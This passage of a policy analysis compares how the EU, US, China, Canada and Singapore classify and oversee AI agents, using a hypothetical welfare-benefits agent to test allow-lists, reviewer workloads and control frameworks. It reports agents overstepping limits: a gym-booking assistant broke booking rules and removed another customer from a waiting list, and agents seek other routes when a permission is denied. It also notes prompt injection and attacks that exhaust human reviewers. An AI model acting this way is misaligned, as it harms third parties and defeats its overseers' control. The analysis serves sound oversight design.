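The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification on a system's intended purpose. Human involvement does not change that purpose, so a provider cannot avoid a high-risk classification by adding a caseworker. Human oversight is instead one of the duties that follow from the classification, which avoids the circular role it plays in the OCC's tiers. The guidelines were still a draft in May 2026, so the wording may change.

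Systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence decisions. To qualify, a system must meet at least one of four conditions.

| Condition | Example at the welfare ministry |
| --- | --- |
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Filing scanned letters under the right claim number |
| It improves the result of completed human work | Correcting the grammar of a caseworker's decision letter |
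| It detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Showing auditors that one office suspends far more payments than before |
| It prepares for an assessment | Translating a foreign payslip before a caseworker reads it |

The exemption never applies if the system profiles people, which broadly means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about them. The tool that files letters would lose the exemption if it also predicted which claimants were likely to miss deadlines. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The provider still makes the first judgement, as a US agency does when it rebuts the presumption.

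The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Date of application |
| --- | --- |
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
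| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The later dates are fixed regardless of when standards appear (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities cannot rely on this exemption indefinitely. A European ministry could therefore start the benefits agent in early 2027 without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. It would still have to respect the prohibitions and other law, and it would be wise to build the agent to the coming requirements rather than rebuild it later.

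### China's three kinds of decision

China has a policy specifically for agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued it on 8 May. In the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, it calls for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

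- those reserved exclusively for the user
- those that need the user's authorisation
- those the agent may make itself

The user keeps the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and has the final say over them. The agent must not go beyond what the user authorised.

The policy's three groups apply to individual decisions, which suits agents better than a label for the whole system. But the policy does not specify which decisions belong in each group. It also leaves open whether users must authorise each action or can give standing permission in advance. For the benefits agent, one signature could authorise a single suspension or every suspension for a year. Authorising a year of suspensions at once would provide very little control.

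The word "user" is also a problem in public services, where the caseworker uses the benefits agent but the claimant loses the money if it makes a mistake. Giving the user the final say would protect the caseworker's authority but not necessarily give the claimant any right to object. M-25-21 is better on this point because it calls for human review and appeal for the people affected.

The Chinese policy also treats uses differently by sector and risk. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the internet regulator and the sector's own regulator are to decide where agents are allowed. They can require developers to file their agents with the authorities, have them tested and recall faulty products. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, the policy relies on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. It does not list the sensitive sectors.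 Geopolitechs expects the stricter rules to cover government approval agents, which would probably include the benefits agent, but the policy also encourages agents for social insurance and administrative approval. A ministry would need the detailed rules to know its duties.

### Lists of allowed actions and lists of forbidden ones

An agency can turn these categories into permissions by writing an allow-list or a deny-list. An allow-list lets the agent do only what is listed, while a deny-list lets it do anything except what is listed. The two can treat familiar actions the same way, but an action nobody foresaw is prohibited under an allow-list and permitted under a deny-list.

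The table sorts the benefits agent's actions, using China's three kinds of decision and treating the caseworker as the user.

| Action | Who decides | Under an allow-list | Under a deny-list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read a claim file | Agent | Allowed for the claim it is working on | Allowed for any claim, unless the list forbids browsing |
| Request a missing document | Agent | Allowed with a standard letter | Allowed in any wording |
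| Update a case record | Agent for document status; caseworker authorises other changes | Allowed for document status; other fields need approval | Allowed for every field that the list does not protect |
| Suspend a payment | Caseworker authorises each one | Allowed after approval | Forbidden without approval |
| Change bank details | Reserved for the caseworker | Not listed, so blocked | Forbidden |
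| Close a claim with a tool from last night's update | Nobody has decided | Not listed, so blocked | Not listed, so allowed |

The last row is the best argument for an allow-list. If the ministry leaves a useful action off an allow-list, the work waits for a caseworker, but if it leaves a dangerous action off a deny-list, the agent can take that action until somebody notices. Officials writing a deny-list will also miss something, because they have to imagine everything a capable agent might do.

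An allow-list can also block reasonable actions. A claimant in hospital might need a longer deadline, but the agent could not grant it unless somebody had listed that action. If such cases arise often, staff may add broad permissions in a hurry. A deny-list may be good enough for actions where mistakes do little harm, such as searching public registers. For actions that take money from people, an allow-list seems worth the extra delay.

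An allow-list also restricts little if its entries are broad. The single entry "run a database command" could let an agent read, alter or delete every record in the database. A useful entry names the action, what it applies to and the conditions, for example "suspend one payment on a working-age claim after a caseworker has approved that suspension". The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends authorising and monitoring each agent separately, because many may share one model.

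The ministry should probably use both an allow-list, which would set the default, and a short deny-list of actions and results that nobody may authorise without going back to the senior official who approved the agent.

Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider fears of runaway agents overstated because people can set hard limits on agents' access, spending and computing use. That holds only if the limits work, so a written list of permitted, restricted and prohibited uses needs technical enforcement.

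### Allowed steps that lead to a forbidden result

Suppose the benefits agent may request documents and update their status, but needs approval to suspend a payment. It marks a payslip as overdue. Overnight, the ministry's old ten-line program detects the overdue mark and stops the payment. The agent took only permitted actions, but a claimant has lost money without a caseworker's approval.

Under the EU's draft guidelines, assessors would consider linked actions together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, so splitting the work among several exempt agents would not avoid classification. M-25-21 leads to a similar conclusion. The ten-line program is not AI under the memorandum, but the agent's overdue mark is an AI output and was the main reason the payment stopped.

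Officials would do better to prohibit the result than to list forbidden sequences of actions. The rule could be that no program may stop a payment without a caseworker's approval. Staff could check this by comparing stopped payments with recorded approvals. A list cannot solve the problem because there are too many possible sequences. Even an agent with only six actions could take five steps in 7,776 different ways if it could repeat actions.

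### Advice that people follow automatically

When an agent recommends a suspension and a caseworker approves it, the three sets of rules can give different answers.

| Rule | What the classification depends on | Does it cover the recommendation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DHS prohibition | AI output is the sole basis | Probably not, if the caseworker considers anything else |
| M-25-21, high-impact | AI output is a principal basis | Yes, if it is a main reason for the decision |
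| EU, high-risk | The system's intended purpose | Yes, regardless of the caseworker's role |

The DHS wording is the easiest to avoid, because a caseworker who glances at one other document could claim that the AI was not the sole basis. The EU wording is the hardest to avoid, but it also covers agents whose advice staff examine carefully. The US test comes closest to what matters, which is how much the advice affects the decision, but it is the hardest to apply because an agency has to find out how its staff behave.

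In federal hiring, the category can depend on how recruiters use the AI. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's human resources agency thinks AI that helps evaluate applicants is likely to fall outside the high-impact category. Yet M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. The two positions are compatible if recruiters read every application and treat the AI's output as one opinion. But if they read only the ten applications that the AI ranks highest, the AI has in effect rejected everyone else.

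An agency could test directly whether an agent's advice is a principal basis for its decisions. Suppose the welfare ministry took 200 claims that the agent had flagged for suspension and hid the recommendation from caseworkers for a random half. If caseworkers suspended 55 of the 100 claims without seeing the recommendation and 96 of the 100 with it, the advice would be changing about 41 decisions in every 100. That would be strong evidence that the advice was a principal basis. A small difference would be weaker evidence that it was not, because the agent and the caseworkers might be applying the same mistaken rule.

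### A purpose that widens over time

In January the ministry approves the benefits agent to find missing documents. In April a manager uses its notes to choose claimants for fraud interviews, and by July the debt team is using them to decide whose overpayments to recover first. The agent still reads the same files and writes the same notes, so a check of its permissions would find nothing wrong. The ministry could detect the change only if it had a rule about how the notes may be used.

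M-25-21 calls for reassessment after a significant change of purpose, but it also directs agencies to share their custom-built models and code. DHS added similar instructions to its directive. Bowman warns in FedScoop that one part of the department will use a model that another part had reviewed for a different mission. Sharing saves money and can spread well-tested software, but the new team may learn little about its own use from the earlier review.

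In the EU, the provider defines the intended purpose and classifies the system before it goes on the market or into service. If a debt team starts using an agent's notes two years later, the provider may not know. The ministry is better placed to notice, provided its approval names the purpose, the team and the group of claimants, and has an end date. The debt team's request would then count as a new use, and the ministry would have to classify it as permitted, restricted or prohibited before the team saw any notes.

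## Who has to act at each tier?

When the debt team asks for the benefits agent's notes, somebody at the ministry has to judge the request and answer it. Every duty attached to a risk tier likewise needs a person to carry it out. A rule requiring human oversight does little until the ministry decides who will oversee the agent, with what powers and for how many hours a day.

### Six roles to fill

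| Role | Task | Example at the welfare ministry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service owner | Runs the service and answers for what the agent does in it | Head of working-age benefits |
| Assessor | Rates the agent and checks the evidence | Specialist from outside the benefits division |
| Approver | Accepts the remaining risk or refuses it | The ministry's most senior civil servant |
| Watcher | Approves individual actions or monitors them | Caseworkers and a duty officer |
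| Stopper | Switches off the agent or some of its permissions | The duty officer, with an engineer on call |
| Appeals body | Reconsiders decisions for the people they affect | A tribunal |

One person can hold several of these roles. Whoever watches the agent should usually be able to stop it too. If the duty officer sees suspensions jump in the evening but only an engineer at the supplier can cut off the agent's access, the agent will go on suspending payments until the officer reaches the engineer. Appeals should go to somebody who had no part in the original decision, because a caseworker who approved a suspension is unlikely to judge it afresh.

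At the more serious tiers, the owner and the assessor should be different people, mainly because the owner may have an incentive to underrate the risk. The head of working-age benefits, for example, may have a budget that already counts the agent's savings, and a lower tier would bring fewer duties and an earlier launch. Even a scrupulous owner who has spent a year on the project may find it hard to imagine how it could fail. An outsider is more likely to ask questions such as what happens to claimants who reply on paper.

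An outside assessor takes time and knows less about benefit claims than the agent's owner. For an agent that sorts incoming post, the owner's assessment is probably good enough.

### Canada's duties, level by level

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making assigns many of these roles. It attaches duties to the four impact levels that the federal questionnaire produces, with Level IV the most serious. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that only give an officer a recommendation or a summary, as well as pilots whose outputs affect real clients. It would cover the benefits agent with or without a caseworker. It might also cover the ten-line program that suspends claims after 21 days, unless the 21-day rule comes straight from the law.

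The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table follows the November 2024 draft of the new duties in the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The adopted wording may differ in detail, but the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* gives the same numbers of experts as the draft.

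| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone; staff check quality and can override it | As Level I | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Notice to clients | Plain-language notice in every service channel | As Level I | The notice also directs clients to the published explanation | As Level III |
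| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also individual reasons when a decision denies a benefit or service, or involves regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Staff training | General, by role | As Level I | Also technical, and repeated | As Level III |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme | As Level I | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

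The deputy head is the department's most senior civil servant, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. The draft requires more at the lower levels than the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which required no approval for Levels I and II and no notice to clients of Level I systems. Some duties apply at every level, such as monitoring outcomes and telling clients how to challenge a decision. The Secretariat explains that carrying out the duties does not lower a system's level, because only a new assessment can do that.

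Under the draft, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another senior official named by the deputy head, is responsible for completing the questionnaire. At Level I, the same official can therefore run the service, assess the system and approve it. Level II adds an outside expert, and at Level III approval comes from someone higher up who does not run the programme.

This seems a sensible way to use reviewers' time, but the owner's answers set the level, and the level determines whether anyone else checks those answers. Peer reviewers first compare the questionnaire with the project's documents to confirm the level, and they should go no further until the department has dealt with any discrepancy. Level I doesn't require this check, even though an assessment that understates a system's risk would place it there. A department could close much of this gap by having a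 reviewer check a random sample of its Level I systems.

The reviewers are also only partly independent. The department picks the reviewer, may pay for the review, and can reject the recommendations if it gives a reason. Under the guide, reviewers must disclose previous work on the system, personal or professional ties, and payment as possible conflicts of interest. The guide recommends experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. A review may take one to three months. Level IV systems need two independent reports.

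A more serious problem is that the benefits agent needs a person to make the final decision only if it reaches Level III. Under the current scoring, a system with the worst possible answers about both its decision and its impact can still be at Level II. The ministry could then let the agent suspend payments on its own, with staff checking quality and able to override it. It would be safer to require a person to decide every suspension, whatever the system's level.

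### In the loop or on the loop

Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication on clinical trials, notes that people often use "human in the loop" loosely. It says the term should mean that a human approves an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" only monitors. An official who reads "human in the loop" in a vendor's proposal should ask whether the action goes ahead if the human does nothing. If it does, the human is on the loop at best.

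Approval in advance can work if the action can wait and the reviewer has the time and information to find problems with it. For example, when a claimant's reply is still in the scanning queue, the caseworker needs to see that queue. Rereading the agent's summary would only make the caseworker more confident in the mistake.

The form of approval matters too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two forms that Amazon Web Services offers in its agent product. In one, the user confirms the proposed action. In the other, the agent hands back control so that the user can change the details or add context. The second suits suspensions better, because a caseworker could extend the deadline instead of only approving or rejecting the suspension.

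Monitoring works when the duty officer can step in before much harm builds up. If the agent suspends 200 payments over an eight-hour day, or 25 an hour, an officer who needs half an hour to notice a problem and stop the agent would be too late for about 12 of them. If a faulty update made the agent suspend 20 a minute, it would suspend 600 in the same half hour. Monitoring therefore suits actions that staff can easily undo, such as changes to a document's status. It suits suspensions only if something else limits how fast the agent can make them.

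*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they run, because checking finished work cannot reliably catch agents' errors and tests before deployment cannot cover every sequence of actions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, has a checklist that calls for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter methods elsewhere.

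### How many reviewers would the benefits agent need?

Suppose the ministry requires approval for the 200 daily suspensions and for 300 other actions, such as unusual letters and changes to important records. That is 5% of the agent's 10,000 daily actions. If each takes six minutes to review, the load is:

10,000 × 0.05 × 6 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours a day

At 7.5 hours a day each, this work would take 6.7 people, or about seven full-time officers who do nothing else. Each would review about 71 cases a day. If a fifth of staff were on leave, ill or in training at any time, the ministry would need to employ nine to have seven at work.

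Now suppose budget cuts leave four reviewers for the 500 daily cases. They have 30 hours a day in total, enough for 300 cases at six minutes each, so 200 cases go unread every day and the backlog reaches 4,000 after 20 working days. They could instead keep up by spending 3.6 minutes on each case. The records would then show that a person had approved every suspension both before and after the cuts, and only the time per case would reveal that the control had changed. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* lists both outcomes among the limits of human review: high volumes create bottlenecks, and tired reviewers pay less attention or defer to the AI (automation bias).

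At least one US official thinks his department has already reached this point. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a Washington conference on 21 October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He blamed cuts to staff and contract support, and would let agents do the work and report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

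This was one official's view and does not establish the department's policy. His conditions were that agents have minimal privileges and a minimal role, and that they run without a person only where the agency manages risk well, has analysed its networks and keeps a protected zone between its internal systems and the outside. Staff would monitor the networks and tools continuously.

Those conditions could make sense for an agent that scans software for faults. They fit the benefits agent badly, because the power to stop somebody's income is not a minimal privilege, and a well-defended network would not prevent an authorized agent from wrongly suspending benefits. OMB's memorandum would still require human oversight of a high-impact use unless the chief AI officer waived that requirement.

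Officials from other agencies at the same event described different responses. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection favours humans in the loop and said that whoever hands over a dangerous tool remains responsible for the consequences. The National Institutes of Health is building shared infrastructure to apply policies and data rules to AI deployments. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models and monitors them continuously. The State Department trains new foreign service officers in how to use AI and how not to, and the Library of Congress has created an "AI ops" role to help staff who build their own uses of AI. Training and a short list of approved models may reduce the number of cases that a person needs to read, but none of these measures replaces that person.

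### How well do people check agents?

The load calculation assumes that six minutes of review catches mistakes, but recent experiments give reasons to doubt this. In a preregistered study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 participants in one group had to approve or refuse an agent's actions as it worked. Each participant saw seven actions that overreached, and the group approved 96 of these 238 requests, or 40%.

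That figure comes from an exploratory analysis, and the participants were not caseworkers with a legal duty to claimants, but it is still useful for checking assumptions. If the benefits agent proposed ten wrongful suspensions a day and caseworkers did no better than the participants, they would approve four of them, and those households would lose their payments. The refusal rate of about 60% happens to match the earlier break-even example, which assumed that caseworker approval would remove that share of the harm.

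Reviewers can look diligent and still miss an error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their success at finding defects varied a great deal between tasks, but their confidence hardly changed. A ministry would therefore learn little from asking its caseworkers whether they feel able to check the agent, or from a log showing that they opened every file.

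A better interface may not solve this. In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when the display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In a benefits office, this added confidence could make matters worse, since a confident caseworker is less likely to ask a colleague.

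One reason approval fails is that people get too many requests and too little information in each. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without its effect on the files. Some reports had both problems. Because the sample includes only problem reports, it does not show how often approval fails overall. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, adds that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than growing trust.

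Most of this evidence comes from software and computer tasks. Caseworkers may do better because they know their field, or worse after reviewing dozens of cases in a day. Testing them with planted errors would show whether they do better or worse. *Human review*, part of the audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends that organisations test their review process on a sample of decisions and log when reviewers override the system and what they considered. The override log alone would leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

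### Can a human reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm as well as fail to help. He cites evidence that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. They defer to an algorithm's bad advice and often override its good advice. The oversight requirement still reassures everyone involved, so agencies adopt tools they might otherwise have rejected as too unreliable or controversial. When a tool causes harm, vendors and senior officials can blame the reviewer, who had the least say in choosing it.

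Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

The 2026 experiments support his premise for agents, though he wrote before such agents were common. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a related mistake, in which policymakers respond to a machine's weaknesses by inserting a person, as if the combination would have the strengths of both. The paper also distinguishes the roles that person might serve. A caseworker might be there to correct errors, give claimants reasons, treat them with dignity, or take the blame. A ministry that does not say which role it wants may staff the post for one purpose and cite another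 when defending it in court.

This last point also limits Green's argument. A caseworker who catches only 60% of wrongful suspensions still spares some households, and may be the only person a claimant can tell about the lost letter. Removing the caseworker would not fix the agent's faults. Green's objection is therefore much stronger against using a reviewer to justify deploying a doubtful agent than against keeping a reviewer once the agent has passed on other grounds. The approver can avoid relying too heavily on the reviewer by asking for the measured catch rate and deciding whether the harm that gets through is acceptable. If nobody has measured the rate, the approver should not count the reviewer as a working control.

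### Fewer approvals, time limits and safe defaults

One answer to these problems is to ask people for approval less often. Microsoft told a US government consultation that agents should send only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a human reviewer, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Anthropic and Perplexity, in their responses, called approval fatigue a core vulnerability. If the ministry required approval only for the 200 suspensions, seven officers would have about 15 minutes for each, enough to open the file and check the scanning queue.

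Choosing which cases to review is the difficult part. An agent's uncertainty is a poor guide, because the agent that saw no reply after three weeks had no reason to be unsure. Impact is a safer guide, since a suspension is serious however confident the agent is. Staff could also review a small random sample of the remaining cases, in case the ministry has misjudged which actions matter.

Letting people write rules in advance to reduce the number of prompts does not reliably help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who wrote their own policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions as they arose (95% confidence interval about 10 to 40 points), though the policy group had only 16 people at that stage. This is a reason for caution about rules that individual users write on their own.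 A ministry's allow-list might do better because specialists can draft and test it over weeks, but the ministry would have to measure whether it does.

Each request should also give the reviewer enough information to judge the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts show whether staff could recover from the action. For a suspension, that would include how long it takes to restore the payment and, if the ministry knows it, the date the claimant's rent is due. The request should also link to the original documents, since Google DeepMind has warned of attacks that would tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

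Time limits cancel requests that nobody answers. A proposed suspension might expire after two working days, because the facts may change in the meantime, for example if a missing payslip arrives. The agent would then have to check the file again before making a new request. Without a limit, a caseworker clearing a 4,000-case backlog could approve a suspension that was justified a month ago but no longer is.

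When a request expires, the system needs a default. If the request was to suspend a payment, the payment should continue, so that people don't lose money because an office is understaffed. But if 40 justified suspensions expired each day and each was delayed by a week, at £90 a week, the ministry would overpay £3,600 for each day's expired requests, though it might recover some of that. Managers could at least use this figure to see what the shortage of reviewers costs.

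Refusing a request by default when nobody answers is not always safe. If the agent proposes an emergency payment to somebody with no food, refusal could do more harm than paying a small sum that turns out to be undeserved. The approver should therefore set the default for each type of action before launch, and unanswered urgent requests should go to a second officer. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents by design look for another route when a user denies a permission request. If a request to suspend a payment expires without approval, the system should therefore block every other way the agent has of stopping that payment.

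## Which controls lower the risk, and what should reopen a tier?

Putting the benefits agent in a serious tier protects claimants only if the ministry also limits what the agent can do, catches its mistakes sooner or makes them easier to undo. The ministry has to recheck these controls when something changes, because a limit that worked in January may fail after the supplier replaces the model in June.

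### From harms to controls: the GovTech framework

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has a method for choosing controls, which Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) describe in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. It shares an abbreviation with the TrustX framework, but TrustX sorts agents into tiers, while GovTech's method matches harms with controls. It has five steps:

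1. **List what the agent consists of and what it can do.** Its components are the model, instructions, tools and memory. Its design covers how agents connect, who can access what, and monitoring. Its capabilities are the actions it can take by itself, such as sending official letters or changing files.
2. **Link each item to specific harms.** Each entry in a "risk register" combines an item from the list, a way it could fail and the resulting hazard. The agent may make a mistake, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction.
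3. **Rate each harm.** Assessors score impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and keep the harms that reach a threshold on both.
4. **Apply the controls linked to each remaining harm.** Level 0 controls are mandatory, level 1 controls can be adapted, and level 2 controls are recommended for high-risk systems.
5. **Judge the residual risk.** If it is still unacceptable, the organisation adds further measures.

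Khoo and colleagues focus on capabilities because a list of products would soon be out of date. Many tools do the same job, and a single tool can allow many actions. People without technical training can also understand a risk more easily when it is tied to an action, such as "the agent sends letters".

The table applies the method to the benefits agent. The controls come from GovTech's draft register, and the remaining risks are invented examples.

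| Part of the agent | Possible harm | Controls | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability: official letters | A letter promises money that the claimant is not due | Fixed templates; human approval for sensitive matters | The agent sends the wrong template |
| Capability: changing data | The agent overwrites a claimant's record | Write access only where necessary; recoverable earlier versions | Nobody notices the wrong entry |
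| Capability: transactions | The agent exceeds its authority over payments | The agent only proposes; a separate program carries out the transaction | The program carries out a mistaken proposal |
| Component: memory | A false note from one case affects later ones | Limits on what the agent may store; a log of changes | The agent stores a permitted but inaccurate note |
| Design: monitoring | A fault continues for weeks | Central records in a standard format | Staff do not read the records |

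In one of the framework's examples, a hypothetical research agent has 38 applicable risks. The company keeps those with an impact of at least 3 and a likelihood of at least 4, which leaves ten risks and 17 controls. The risk that a malicious website could plant instructions for the agent is one of the ten, and it scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood.

The thresholds make the work manageable, but they can exclude rare disasters. If the ministry gave a mass wrongful suspension an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2, it would fall below the research company's likelihood threshold and need no explicit mitigation, while a moderate problem with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 would still need it. The ministry could fix this by keeping every harm with an impact of 5, regardless of likelihood.

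The examples are also hard to retrace. A second hypothetical agent, which writes code, has 48 applicable risks, but the published register contains only 46. The examples were probably based on a different version of the register. An auditor would need to know which version an assessor had used.

Khoo and colleagues suggest including only risks backed by research or real cases, which keeps speculation out of the register. But a welfare ministry with a new kind of agent may be the first to encounter a harm, so it should be able to add plausible risks.

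The last step, assessing the remaining risk, is the least developed. Khoo and colleagues expect significant risk to remain after several controls, partly because filters trained on old attacks may miss new ones and because capabilities can interact. They give no method for calculating this risk and have not yet tested the framework empirically.

Residual risk is harder to calculate when controls overlap. Suppose caseworkers catch 60% of wrongful suspensions and an automatic check catches 50%. If they miss cases independently, 20% of the wrongful suspensions get through. But if both rely on the agent's summary and neither looks in the scanning queue, they may miss the same claimants. In the worst case, the automatic check catches nothing that the caseworkers missed, and 40% get through. Assessors should therefore test the controls together before they assign the agent a lower residual risk.

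### Singapore's model framework: limits, identity and approval

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives broader guidance to organisations that deploy agents. It published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, making it follow a set procedure where one exists, and preparing a way to take it offline.

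IMDA generally prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in the agent's prompt. If the benefits agent must not change bank details, the ministry should remove that permission from the agent's login. A prompt instruction is weaker because the agent may ignore it or an attacker may get round it.

In Singapore's sandbox with Google, testers gave an agent both relevant and irrelevant personal details for a social assistance application. The agent included the irrelevant ones in what IMDA calls a significant number of cases. Its logged reasoning suggested that it sometimes judged them relevant or assumed it had to include everything. IMDA suggests that these findings could lead to more specific prompts. Withholding the irrelevant details from the agent would be safer where staff can identify them in advance.

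IMDA also wants each agent to have its own identity, linked to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. A central register would list every agent and its permissions, and records would show whether an agent acted independently or for a particular user. In general, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If a trainee caseworker cannot open fraud files, the trainee's agent should not be able to open them either. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not work well when one agent serves several people with different permissions, or creates other agents to help it.

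IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. Checking unusual behaviour could catch problems the ministry did not foresee, but only if the ministry knows what the agent normally does. IMDA also suggests that reviewers could edit an agent's plan before the agent starts, or give written reasons before deciding on a high-risk action. Both take time, which matters when reviewers are scarce.

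GovTech's use of coding assistants is one of the framework's public-sector cases. In October 2025, the agency let its own employees use two assistants, but only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access. The assistants could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. During this phase, GovTech built central logging and had testers attack its planned controls. It then began a second phase for developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow.

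GovTech also reduced approval requests by letting users run some commands in a sandbox. This is sensible because a mistake inside a properly closed sandbox cannot spread. But IMDA's account includes no error or incident rates, so we cannot tell how much the phased approach reduced harm.

### The advice from five countries' cyber security agencies

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published more cautious guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It sorts the risks into five groups.

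| Risk group | What can go wrong | Example for the benefits agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | The agent has too much access, or somebody steals its identity | An attacker uses the agent's login to read every claim |
| Design and configuration | Permission checks are out of date, or systems are poorly separated | The agent keeps using an approval that a caseworker has withdrawn |
| Behaviour | The agent takes shortcuts, misreads its task or follows planted instructions | Told to clear a backlog, it suspends the difficult claims |
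| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | A debt-collection agent acts on a false "overdue" mark |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Three systems each log part of the case |

An incident in Australia illustrates the behaviour group. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The user got what they wanted, but someone who had never used the agent lost their place. In a benefits office, the ministry could likewise be satisfied with an agent's work while claimants were harmed.

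The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to expand access and autonomy in stages. They also suggest considering alternatives, including dropping a low-value process. The advice on low-risk tasks makes more sense as guidance on where to start, because the agencies also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which would hardly be necessary if every organisation kept to low-risk tasks. Read strictly, the advice would also rule out most of the benefits agent's work, because even a request for a payslip involves personal data.

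A welfare ministry might start by letting the agent file scanned letters, then allow it to request documents, and only later let it propose suspensions. Success at one stage is weak evidence about the next, because an agent can file 50,000 letters correctly without having to judge whether a claimant has a good reason for a late reply. The ministry would need to test the agent on suspensions separately before letting it propose them.

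The agencies also warn that results from current evaluation methods can vary with small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, which can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". It is therefore hard to know when an agent is ready for more authority. The best response is to rely mainly on limits that work even if predictions about the agent are wrong. The agencies similarly recommend putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

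### What each control does, and the evidence for it

Official guidance recommends most of the controls below, but Khoo and colleagues, IMDA and the six agencies don't report any measurements of how much they reduce harm. For each control, the table includes a test that the welfare ministry could run.

| Control | Harm it addresses | Evidence that it works | Possible test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
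| Least privilege (only the access the agent needs) | Misuse of unnecessary access | No measured effect in the guidance | Use the agent's login to try forbidden actions |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of stolen or forgotten access | No measured effect in the guidance | Try an expired credential |
| Transaction limits | Many errors in a short time | Company descriptions, without results | Send a burst of dummy suspensions |
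| Approval points | Single serious mistakes | Experiments show partial protection | Plant known errors among the cases |
| Logs | Errors and victims that nobody finds | Useful for diagnosis in Singapore's sandbox | Trace everyone affected by a known fault |
| Emergency stop | Harm that continues after staff notice it | No measured effect in the guidance | Time an unannounced drill |

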